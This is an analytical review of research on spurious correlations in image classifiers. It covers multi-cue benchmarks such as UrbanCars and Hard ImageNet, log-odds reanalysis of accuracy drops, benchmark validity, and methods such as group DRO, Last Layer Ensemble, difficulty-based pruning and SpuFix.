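Having a few images that show the cues separately is not much better than having none. Suppose six photographs show snow without a skier and six show a skier without snow. If the classifier is right about 70% of the time on each set, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so only a huge difference in reliance on the two cues would be visible.

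Researchers can create the missing combinations by editing photographs, but changing one cue at a time can still mislead them. If either snow or a skier is enough for the classifier to answer "ski", erasing only the skier or replacing only the snow doesn't change the answer. Both cues then seem irrelevant, although changing both would change the answer. If the classifier answers "ski" only when both cues are present, changing either one changes the answer, and each cue seems to account for the whole effect. Researchers need to test all four combinations of the two cues to tell these cases apart.

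### Why drops in accuracy do not add up

UrbanCars contains all four combinations of common and uncommon backgrounds and second objects. Li and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by 69.2 percentage points when both were uncommon, while the separate drops for an uncommon background and an uncommon second object add up to 26.5 points. Most of the difference comes from measuring the effects in percentages.

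Suppose, for example, that the car contributes 1 point towards the right answer, each of two cues adds or subtracts 2 points, and the classifier is right whenever the total is positive. The total is 5 with two helpful cues, 1 with one helpful and one misleading cue, and −3 with two misleading cues. The classifier is therefore wrong only when both cues are misleading, even though each cue changes the total by the same amount in every image.

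A fairer test of whether two cues interact uses a scale on which independent evidence adds up. For an accuracy p, the log-odds are:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

By Bayes' rule, pieces of evidence that are independent within each class add on this scale. The calculation that follows uses the published figures for UrbanCars but does not come from the paper. It first needs the accuracy a with both cues common, which Li and colleagues' weighted average implies:

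0.9025a + 0.0475 × 82.3 + 0.0475 × 86.4 + 0.0025 × 28.4 = 97.6

This gives a = 99.2%. The next table converts the accuracies to log-odds and adds the two separate changes to predict the result when both cues are uncommon.

| Cues in the test image | Accuracy | Log-odds | Change from both common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both common | 99.2% | 4.82 | |
| Only background uncommon | 82.3% | 1.54 | −3.28 |
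| Only second object uncommon | 86.4% | 1.85 | −2.97 |
| Both uncommon, predicted | about 19% | −1.43 | −6.25 |
| Both uncommon, observed | 28.4% | −0.92 | −5.74 |

Subtracting the percentage drops from 99.2% predicts an accuracy of 69.5%, which is 41 points too high. Adding the drops in log-odds instead gives a prediction about nine points too low. On the log-odds scale, the two cues together did slightly less harm than the sum of their separate effects, so there is no sign that they reinforce each other.

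Even the remaining nine points may be noise. About 125 test images have both cues common, so an accuracy of 99.2% means one error. A second error would lower it to 98.4% and raise the predicted accuracy with both cues uncommon from 19% to 32%, which is above the observed value.

The same arithmetic gives a closer match for MultiCelebA, the face dataset with gender and age as cues. When both cues are uncommon, adding log-odds drops predicts 17% accuracy and adding percentage drops predicts 49.2%. The observed accuracy is 19.0%. For Multi-Color MNIST, the log-odds prediction is at most 5% and the percentage prediction is 76.0%, while the observed accuracy is 20.8%. That dataset has ten classes, and the two colours may favour different wrong digits, so the right digit could come out ahead more often than the log-odds calculation implies.

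Percentages are more useful than log-odds for showing how often a classifier fails, and this one was wrong on 72% of the cars with two uncommon cues. The log-odds calculation is also only a rough guide to how the network combines its evidence, because accuracy measures the share of images it classifies correctly, not its confidence in each image.

Percentages also make it hard to tell how much of a loss in accuracy each cue causes. When both cues start out common, changing the background lowers accuracy by 16.9 points, and then changing the second object lowers it by another 53.9. In the opposite order, changing the object lowers accuracy by 12.8 points and changing the background by another 58.0. The background's share of the 70.8-point loss is thus either 16.9 or 58.0, depending on which cue changes first. The Shapley value is a compromise that averages each cue's share over all possible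 orders, giving about 37 points to the background and 33 to the object. But calculating it requires the accuracy for every combination of cues, and ten cues have 1,024 combinations, most of them too rare to measure.

### Cues shared by several classes

Suppose snow appears in 95% of ski photographs, 60% of dog sled photographs and 2% of photographs in each of the other 13 classes in Hard ImageNet. Snow is then 47.5 times as common with skis as with patios, but only 1.6 times as common with skis as with dog sleds. If a classifier used snow in proportion to these figures, snow would push it strongly from "patio" towards "ski", weakly from "dog sled" towards "ski", and not at all from "ski" towards "dog sled". A single number therefore can't describe the classifier's reliance on snow unless it is clear which classes are being compared.

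Sorting images by whether a cue helps or misleads is also harder with more than two classes. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied how choosing a small part of a training set affects reliance on spurious cues. For class y and cue a, they define:

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a)

Images with a value above 1 are "bias-aligning", because the cue is more common in their class than in the dataset as a whole, and those with a value below 1 are "bias-conflicting". If all 15 classes are equally common, the invented figures for snow give a value of 7.9 for skis, 5.0 for dog sleds and 0.17 for every other class. A snowy dog sled thus counts as bias-aligning, although snow favours "ski" over "dog sled". The label is correct in that snow favours "dog sled" over the other 13 classes, but it hides the one mistake that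 snow is likely to cause, which is classifying the dog sled as skis. This can't happen with two classes, because a cue that is more common than average in one must be less common than average in the other.

The number of classes also affects how much harm two misleading cues do. Suppose the object contributes 3 points to the right class, and each misleading cue contributes 2 points to a wrong one. If both cues point to the same wrong class, as they must in UrbanCars, which has only two classes, that class wins by 4 to 3, but if they point to different wrong classes, the right class wins by 3 to 2. A classifier could therefore look more robust on a benchmark with many classes, even if it relied on each cue just as much.

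### Training images that do not stand out

When nobody has labeled the cues, researchers often try to find the relevant training images from how a network learns them. A common score for the difficulty of an image is the distance between the network's probabilities p and the correct answer y, measured early in training:

difficulty = ‖p − y‖₂

With two classes, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a difficulty score of 0.14, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.13. If the network has already learned a strong cue, images with the cue will tend to have low scores and exceptions high ones. Fazla and Hashemi prove a version of this for a simplified model in which the network learns the spurious cue faster than the core features. In that model, the cue shifts the loss up or down regardless of how strong the core features are, so any score that rises with the loss mostly reflects the cue.

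Mulchandani and Kim argue that this approach fails when the cue is weaker. They trained a network to classify CelebA faces as male or female. The spurious cue was eyeglasses, which appeared in 10% of the male training images and none of the female ones. When the training set had no men with glasses, the network was highly accurate on women with glasses. Adding a few men with glasses lowered this accuracy significantly.

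Mulchandani and Kim then sorted the training images by difficulty and found that the men with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. The result was similar when half the men wore glasses. They call such a setting unidentifiable. In an identifiable setting, most examples with the cue are in the easier half. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the easiest quarter of the examples contained almost half of those with negation words, and the hardest quarter contained 15%.

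"Unidentifiable" here means that researchers cannot identify the cue from the network's training errors, though other methods could reveal it. An object detector would find most of the glasses if someone thought to look for them, and CelebA already has a label for eyeglasses, so the difficulty matters most for cues that nobody suspects.

Mulchandani and Kim also classify Hard ImageNet as unidentifiable, but on weaker evidence. Without cue labels, they could not count the images with each cue at each level of difficulty. Instead, they use an appendix to show example images with and without the cues across the whole range of difficulty. Such examples would be easy to find even if the cues were distributed quite unevenly. In MultiNLI, for example, which they consider identifiable, 15% of the examples with the cue are in the hardest quarter.

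Dharmasiri and colleagues tested stronger cues more systematically. They ranked training images by different difficulty scores and measured how well each ranking picked out the bias-conflicting images. Their measure was average precision. For each bias-conflicting image, they calculated the share of images ranked at or above it that were bias-conflicting, then averaged these shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of bias-conflicting images in the whole dataset. Two scores that use a network's predictions, including the difficulty score above, did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison.

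A third score counts how often the network learns an image and then forgets it. On a version of UrbanCars with the second object as the cue, it reached 13.8%, well above the 5.0% for a random ranking, but most of the images it ranked highly would still be false alarms. Dharmasiri and colleagues also tried scores that measure how far an image is from similar images in a pretrained network's representation. One of these reached only 5.2% on the same dataset, and 6.8% after fine-tuning.

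Several cues make a per-image score, such as loss, harder to interpret. Suppose an uncommon background adds 2 to an image's loss, an uncommon object adds 1, and a car that is hard to recognise adds 3. A loss of 3 could mean that both cues are uncommon and the car is easy to recognise, or that both cues are common and the car is hard to recognise. The network may also learn the cues at different times, so the ranking of images can depend on when during training the researcher calculates the score.

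*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tries to avoid the question of timing by examining the network after training. It assumes that a network fits most images with a shared rule but has to fit exceptions individually, which makes its predictions for the exceptions more fragile. The method changes each training image slightly and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The method separated exceptions from other images on Waterbirds, but the paper calls itself a demonstration, not a complete empirical study. Waterbirds has one strong cue, so success there does not show that the method would find men with glasses or separate snow from skiers.

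### Disagreement between existing benchmarks

Benchmarks can give conflicting results even without the complications of several cues. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods and found that Waterbirds and CelebA ranked them only somewhat alike, while the results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark and a test for each:

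- **ERM failure:** standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. The test is the standard deviation of accuracy over the groups.
- **Discriminative power:** the benchmark should give different scores to different methods. The test is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. The test compares the agreement between two benchmarks with the difference in how much difficulty their spurious correlations cause.

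To measure that difficulty, Bell and colleagues train two models. One uses standard training. The other gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which penalises reliance on the cue. The statistic K (unrelated to the number of cues above) compares how well they predict the labels of the worst test group:

K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, standard model)]

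A high K means that the reweighted model does much better, so the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty. In altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the background correlated more strongly with the class and fell when noise hid the background.

The table gives the results for seven benchmarks. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better.

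| Benchmark | K | Spread over groups | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

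Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. The case against ImageNetBG is the clearest because its groups differ by less than a point. But it consists of the ImageNet-9 photographs with their original backgrounds, and the version tested had no labels for the cue. The result therefore does not discredit the background score that Li and colleagues used, which compares photographs with swapped backgrounds.

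The other two verdicts are less certain. Bell and colleagues count Animals vs. Plants as a pass, although its spread across methods is 2.96, much closer to ImageNetBG's 2.16 than to Waterbirds' 5.31. MultiNLI's score must include comparisons with image benchmarks, because a slope needs at least two comparisons and their set contained only one other text benchmark. Yet they say elsewhere that values of K from text and image models are not comparable.

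Animals vs. Plants also shows a weakness in the first test. Bell and colleagues built this dataset as a check, and they chose a cue that is too hard for a model to use, the region where each photograph was taken. Accuracy still varied between groups by 6.47 points, which they count as ERM failure. A difference in accuracy between groups is therefore not enough to show that a network relies on the cue that defines them.

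A benchmark's convergent validity depends on which other benchmarks it is compared with. Waterbirds shares the highest score with Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two have the same K and the same group sizes, so they probably raise each other's scores.

Bell and colleagues did not test UrbanCars or Hard ImageNet. UrbanCars would easily meet the first requirement, since its four accuracies have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Convergent validity would be harder to establish, because K measures how difficult a benchmark is but not why. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, has two recorded attributes, race and gender, yet its K of 1.35 is almost the same as that of Waterbirds, which has one. Likewise, two benchmarks with backgrounds and objects as cues could have the same K even if networks relied mainly on the background in the first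 and on the object in the second. A method that reduced reliance on backgrounds would then do well only on the first.

This also limits their practical advice, which is to choose a training method by its results on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. The method chosen this way was the best or joint best in five of eight trials, but datasets with similar K can still differ in their cues.

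Reweighting is less reliable when some groups are rare. In UrbanCars, it would give each image with two uncommon cues a weight of 800, compared with 2.2 for an image with two common ones. Each class has only ten images with two uncommon cues, so the model could memorise them instead of learning to ignore the cues. If adding a third cue left no images in which all three were uncommon, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

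Comparing a one-cue benchmark with a different, two-cue benchmark does not isolate the effect of the second cue. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses CelebA for one cue and UrbanCars for two, and attributes the greater difficulty of UrbanCars both to its nature and to the number of spurious correlations. CelebA contains photographs of faces and UrbanCars contains composite images of cars, so a lower score on UrbanCars could have many causes. The datasets used by Dharmasiri and colleagues allow a better comparison because they include versions of UrbanCars with only the background, only the second object, or both as spurious cues.

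Hard ImageNet lacks the cue labels that all three tests need. Splitting its images by cue strength would create groups for the tests, but each would still mix snow, skiers and trees.

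## What happens when a method targets some of the cues

A training method that reduces a classifier's reliance on backgrounds might leave its reliance on the second object unchanged, or increase it. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars largely to find out which happens. They call an increase Whac-A-Mole, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

The comparison covered four families of methods. General augmentation and regularisation change the training images or penalise the network without targeting a particular cue. Targeted augmentation alters a known cue, for example by swapping backgrounds. The third family uses cue labels on every training image to reweight or resample the groups, and the fourth infers those labels from a network's behaviour early in training.

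### Labels for one cue or for both

Methods that use cue labels give the cleanest test, because a researcher can supply labels for one cue and withhold them for the other. Li and colleagues tried four such methods. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the worst group. Domain-independent training (DI) gives each value of the cue its own final layer. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size, and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer on balanced data. The table shows results for the first three, with gaps in percentage points.

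| Method | Cue labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| DI | Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Group DRO | Second object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DI | Second object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
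| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DI | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With labels for only one cue, all four methods reduced the gap for that cue but widened the gap for the other by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. The group sizes may explain this. A method that has only the background labels treats the 200 urban cars on country backgrounds as one group. In 190 of those images, the second object is still urban, such as a fire hydrant, so the network can classify 95% of the group correctly from that object without learning anything about cars.

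With both labels, both gaps shrank, but a smaller gap does not always mean higher accuracy, because Li and colleagues measure each gap from the in-distribution accuracy, which also fell. The background gap was 15.3 points for the standard network selected with both labels and 10.9 for group DRO with both labels. Yet accuracy on cars where only the background was uncommon was slightly lower with group DRO, at 80.7% compared with 82.3%. Subsampling has the same problem more severely. It cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which has ten images, leaving only about 80 training images across the eight groups, and accuracy with an uncommon background is 66.4%.

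### Amplified or exposed

The wider object gap does not necessarily mean that the network relied more on the second object. The gap compares images with a helpful background, which often outweighs a misleading object after standard training. If a method weakens the background's influence, the same reliance on the object will cause more errors.

The accuracies behind the gaps help distinguish between these explanations. The next table lists these accuracies, derived from the published figures. The first column again comes from the weighted average.

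| Method | Cue labels | Both common | Only background uncommon | Only object uncommon | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 99.4% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO | Background | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| DI | Background | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | Both | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DI | Both | 89.2% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

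When the background is common, an uncommon object lowers accuracy by about 13 points after standard training and 29 points after group DRO with background labels. When the background is uncommon, the drops are 54 and 52 points, so group DRO no longer makes the drop larger. On the log-odds scale, averaged over the two backgrounds, the object's effect is 2.8 after standard training, 2.9 after group DRO and 2.5 after DI. The background's effect falls from 3.1 to 1.3 with group DRO and to about zero with DI. This calculation is rough, especially for accuracies near 100%, but it suggests that the two methods mostly exposed an existing reliance on the object.

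With background labels, group DRO still more than doubled the error rate on cars whose only uncommon cue was the object, from 13.5% to 30.9%. Accuracy improved on cars with two uncommon cues, but the training set has 19 times as many cars with only an uncommon object. Mean accuracy over the four columns stayed at about 74.5%, so group DRO moved errors between groups without reducing the mean error rate. DI did better, with a mean accuracy of 82.5%.

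Some methods seem to have increased reliance on a cue. Subsampling with only the object labels gave 32.9% accuracy on cars with an uncommon background, well below chance. CutMix, a general augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, had a background gap of 45.0 points, almost three times that of standard training. Even when the second object was misleading, changing the background lowered CutMix's accuracy by 82 points, compared with 58 for standard training. This may be because many pasted rectangles show only background but still carry part of their image's label.

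### The order in which a network learns the cues

Labeling cues takes a lot of work, so several methods try to infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the images that the first got wrong. If the first network relied on the background, it should mostly misclassify images with uncommon backgrounds. EIIL also trains a network briefly, then uses it to divide the images into groups. Learning from Failure (LfF) is likewise based on the assumption that a network learns the spurious cue first.

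When there are two spurious cues, the mistakes a network makes depend on when training stops. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the UrbanCars training set, the network relied mainly on the background, and its predictions matched the background label on 82.6% of validation images. During the second pass, that share fell to 71.2%, while the share matching the object label rose from 60.6% to about 71%. Accuracy on the car itself rose only from 55.2% to 63.4%.

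The results of JTT and EIIL changed accordingly.

| Method | Passes before inferring labels | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

One extra pass reversed which gap improved and which got worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the two cues at different times, so that its mistakes at any one moment do not reveal both. This explanation fits the first pass well but the second less well, because by then the network relied about equally on both cues, and its mistakes should have pointed to exceptions to each cue.

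A developer without cue labels has no obvious way to choose between one pass and two, but either choice raised accuracy on cars with two uncommon cues from 28.4% to between 42.5% and 55.8%. LfF did worse, with an object gap of 18.4 points and a combined gap of 63.2 points.

The trade-off is common in these experiments but not universal. Li and colleagues compared their own method with 12 methods and settings that used no cue labels. Nine of the 12 had a larger gap than standard training for one of the two cues. In three of the nine, the increase was under one point, or about one of the 125 test images in a group. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large class scores and uses no information about cues, reduced all three gaps. The object gap fell to 3.6 points and the combined gap to 36.1, but the background gap fell only from 15.3 to 15.0.

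### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, a method for developers who know which types of cue are present but have no labels showing which cues each image contains. It requires a separate augmentation to alter each known cue. Training a single network on all the altered images can go wrong because altering one cue may make another more prominent. For example, repainting an image in another style may make a watermark stand out more.

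The ensemble therefore gives each augmentation its own final layer and adds one for unaltered images. All these layers use the same features. Another layer estimates which augmentation, if any, an image has undergone, and its estimates weight the scores from the others:

score of class y = Σ P(d | x) × score of class y from layer d

Here d is the type of alteration and x is the image. If the estimate for a test image is 80% "background changed" and 20% "unaltered", the layer trained on changed backgrounds has four times the weight of the layer trained on unaltered images. During training, the error of the layer that detects alterations does not change the shared features, since that could make those features encode more information about the cues.

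On UrbanCars, the ensemble had a background gap of 2.1 points, an object gap of 2.7 and a combined gap of 5.9. The combined gap puts its accuracy at 90.8% when both cues are uncommon, compared with 28.4% for standard training. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

The comparison with the other methods is unequal because, for UrbanCars, the augmentations swap backgrounds and second objects between the two classes, which supplies many more of the combinations that are rare in the training set. A developer with ski photographs would have to know that both snow and skiers matter and have a way to replace each. Li and colleagues accept this requirement, citing a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about them.

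They also tested the ensemble on ImageNet with the watermark, texture and background scores. All the networks in the next table use the same fixed ResNet-50 features and differ only in how their final layers were trained.

| Training | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Loss on Stylized ImageNet | Loss on ImageNet-R | Loss on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −25.40 | +30 | 69.43 | 56.22 | 5.19 |
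| Watermark augmentation | −5.78 | +14 | 69.31 | 56.22 | 5.34 |
| Texture augmentation | −25.93 | +36 | 63.99 | 53.24 | 5.66 |
| Background augmentation | −25.01 | +36 | 68.41 | 54.51 | 4.67 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.18 | +10 | 61.00 | 54.89 | 3.82 |

The ensemble improved every score. Each single augmentation worsened at least one score for another cue, which Li and colleagues count as Whac-A-Mole. But the changes are small. The rise in the Carton Gap from 30 to 36 points amounts to three cartons out of 50, and the other increases are about half a point or less. These results are much weaker evidence of a trade-off than those from UrbanCars.

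A further test shows that the separate layers matter. When a single final layer was trained on all the augmented images, the loss on Stylized ImageNet was 66.81 points. When separate layers were weighted equally, the IN-W Gap was −17.77, so most of the benefit for watermarks depends on recognising which alteration an image resembles.

Pretraining on more images can also help with one cue and not another. Li and colleagues found that a transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost 10.39 points on ImageNet-9 when only a new final layer was trained, almost double the 5.36 points lost by the same design trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the loss to 4.44 points, so the larger collection of images is not the only explanation for the extra reliance on backgrounds.

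### Retraining on Hard ImageNet

Moayeri and colleagues tested one method that uses Hard ImageNet's object masks and another that uses its ranking by cue strength. Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), which Singla and colleagues introduced, uses the masks. During training, CoRM gives each image a 50% chance of receiving random noise outside the object. It also adds a penalty when small changes to pixels outside the object would strongly affect the loss.

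For the second method, DFR, Moayeri and colleagues trained the final layer on a balanced subset of the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked images in each class. Both methods kept the features fixed and trained only a new final layer for the 15 classes. Higher accuracy is better except in the three columns where the object is hidden, where lower is better.

| Network | Method | Unaltered | Grey object | Grey box | Tile | RFS, noise 0.25 | RFS, noise 0.5 | Alignment |
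|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Ordinary | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% | −0.19 | −0.35 | 20.90% |
| DeiT | CoRM | 96.39% | 81.02% | 78.74% | 80.75% | 0.02 | −0.19 | 21.57% |
| DeiT | DFR | 96.66% | 81.28% | 77.01% | 77.94% | −0.20 | −0.33 | 21.63% |
| DeiT | Both | 96.52% | 82.35% | 77.01% | 77.81% | −0.10 | −0.29 | 21.99% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% | −0.18 | −0.27 | 18.44% |
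| ResNet-50 | CoRM | 92.91% | 76.20% | 69.12% | 68.32% | −0.08 | −0.27 | 20.43% |
| ResNet-50 | DFR | 94.39% | 73.53% | 67.51% | 66.71% | −0.27 | −0.35 | 18.39% |
| ResNet-50 | Both | 91.31% | 72.59% | 63.64% | 63.90% | −0.23 | −0.31 | 20.35% |

Moayeri and colleagues describe the two methods as "improving numbers across all metrics in our benchmark". Leaving aside accuracy on unaltered images, that is nearly true of the DeiT but not of the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, DFR alone lowered relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) from −0.18 to −0.27 at the weaker noise level and from −0.27 to −0.35 at the stronger one. It also lowered saliency alignment by a negligible 0.05 points. CoRM alone slightly raised accuracy on images with the object painted grey or replaced by a tile.

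Using both methods gave the ResNet-50 its lowest accuracy with the object hidden, but accuracy on unaltered images also fell by 2.9 points. With the grey box, accuracy was 63.64%, compared with 69.39% after ordinary fine-tuning. As a share of unaltered accuracy, that is a drop from 74% to 70%, so part of the difference comes from lower accuracy overall and not from less reliance on the surroundings. For the DeiT, the combination did worse than either method alone when only the object was grey.

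The gains in RFS from CoRM should be interpreted with caution because the test resembles the training. A network trained on noisy backgrounds should handle them better, whether or not it makes more use of the object. The ablation scores, which involve no noise, improved less consistently.

Both methods target the cues as a group. CoRM adds noise to the snow, the skier and the trees, and DFR combines photographs in which the cues are strong overall with photographs in which they are weak overall. Both methods could help to avoid a trade-off because they make the surroundings as a whole less useful. But the three measures could miss a shift in reliance from snow to skiers.

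### Learning a cue from the hardest images

Mulchandani and Kim propose removing the few training images from which a network learns a cue. Their experiment with a line drawn on CIFAR-10 photographs suggests that these are the hardest images. When they drew the line on 100 hard images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, the network misclassified almost every test image of another class that had the line. Drawing it on 100 easy images instead had almost no effect. They had scored difficulty on the original photographs, before adding the line.

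The contrast held for three line widths. With the easy images, the network learned the line at first but stopped relying on it in the second half of training. Between the two extremes, reliance on the line rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

This may happen because training minimises the average loss. Once a network recognises the object in an easy image, that image adds little to the loss, so using the line would hardly lower it further. A hard image keeps adding to the loss until the network can classify it some way, and using the line is an easy way to do so.

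Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern with eyeglasses in CelebA. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% did not improve it. The training set had 2,500 men with glasses, so the remaining 75 seem to have been enough for the network to learn the cue.

To choose those images, the researchers had to know who wore glasses. Their pruning method doesn't need this information because it removes the hardest images in every class, with or without the cue. It can work when the cue is too weak to affect difficulty, because the hardest images then include the hard ones with glasses. The researchers report that pruning improved accuracy on women with glasses while removing only a small share of the data.

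Mulchandani and Kim removed between 4% and 20% of the images in each class of their altered version of Hard ImageNet, and report that the network labeled fewer dog sleds "ski". The evidence is thin, because removing 4% took away only about two dog sled images and four ski images. The range of their chart also limits the improvement to at most ten of the 50 test images.

### When pruning removes the exceptions

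A strong cue reverses the effect of pruning. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are hard because they lack the usual background. Pruning the hardest images would remove many of these birds, and they are the only images that penalise reliance on the background. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim need group labels to prune only within the groups that have the common cue.

With those labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%. The paper calls both results state-of-the-art, but group DRO reaches 77.7% on MultiNLI in its table. On Waterbirds, the lead over the two best competitors is less than one point.

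Dharmasiri and colleagues tested more broadly what happens when a developer keeps only easy or only hard images. They used the same difficulty score and kept 40% of each training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The group-balanced selection in the last column required cue labels.

| Dataset | Random images | Hardest images | Easiest images | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
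| UrbanCars, background only | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
| UrbanCars, second object only | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars, both cues | 16.8% | 23.2% | 7.2% | 50.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the easiest 40% removes the hardest 60%, far more than Mulchandani and Kim removed from Hard ImageNet. It did serious damage on Waterbirds and on two of the three versions of UrbanCars, which is consistent with their warning about strong cues. But it worked best of all on the CelebA task where gender is the cue for hair colour, even though Mulchandani and Kim treat the standard CelebA task as having a strong, identifiable cue. The strength of a cue therefore doesn't reliably predict whether pruning hard images will help.

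The three versions of UrbanCars also show the effect of adding a second cue, since they use the same kind of pictures. With random selection, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% and 52.0% in the two versions with one cue, and 16.8% in the version with both. Keeping the hardest images raised accuracy in the version with both cues by 6.4 points, which would be eight images in a group of 125. Even group-balanced selection reached only 50.4% there, about what guessing would give. The selection could not be fully balanced because each class has just ten images with two uncommon cues.

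Selecting hard images also works only when the subset is large enough. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that it beat random selection only above roughly 10% of the data for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and above 40% for two other datasets. In small subsets with equal numbers from each group, choosing the hardest images in each group led to lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random. Leaving out the hardest 3% of images helped in some of the smallest subsets. Mulchandani and Kim also report that the very hardest images can do harm, but Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest wrong labels and highly unusual pictures as possible causes.

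A dataset with one strong cue and one weak cue would be difficult for either approach. Removing the hardest images might reduce reliance on the weak cue but would also discard exceptions to the strong one. Keeping them would preserve those exceptions but might leave the classifier relying on the weak cue. Neither study tests such a dataset, although real photographs probably often contain cues of unequal strength.

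### Editing the features of a trained network

Neuhaus offers a way to reduce reliance without new labels or retraining. The method, SpuFix, uses the components that people had marked as spurious when building Spurious ImageNet. It subtracts their positive contributions from the score of the class:

new score of class k = old score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum runs over the spurious components of class k. If a bird feeder contributes 4 points to a "hummingbird" score of 9, the new score is 5. The method keeps negative contributions because they don't indicate that a feeder is present.

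The components come from one adversarially trained network, but Neuhaus can apply the correction to other networks. For each spurious component, the method finds the direction in the new network's features that varies most closely with the component across the class's training images, then removes that direction's positive contribution. Neuhaus reports that this consistently reduced reliance on the known cues, even in the best ImageNet classifiers of the time, with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

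SpuFix doesn't retrain the network, so the network can't learn to rely more on another cue. SpuFix can also correct several cues of a class at once. But an undetected cue keeps its full contribution and may determine more predictions once the other cues no longer outweigh it, so the exposure effect in UrbanCars could still occur. Cues that belong to the same component, such as the houses and water in photographs of gondolas, can only be removed together.

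*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for such directions without human inspection. It compares images of different classes that a network assigns to the same class, such as a ski and a dog sled that are both labeled "ski". The features that produce the shared label probably do not define the class. The method finds a small set of K directions that are enough to reproduce these predictions, then retrains the final layer so that those directions alone no longer lead to the right answer.

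The clearest test with more than one attribute used CheXpert chest X-rays, with groups based on combinations of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% with standard training to 75.0%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Using six directions worked best, and Zheng and colleagues note that the dataset also has six spurious attributes. The match may be a coincidence, since these "attributes" are combinations of three racial categories and two genders. Even randomly chosen directions improved the result somewhat.

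Zheng and colleagues report only worst-group and average accuracy for CheXpert, so a network could have become less sensitive to race and more sensitive to gender, or the reverse, without the scores showing it.
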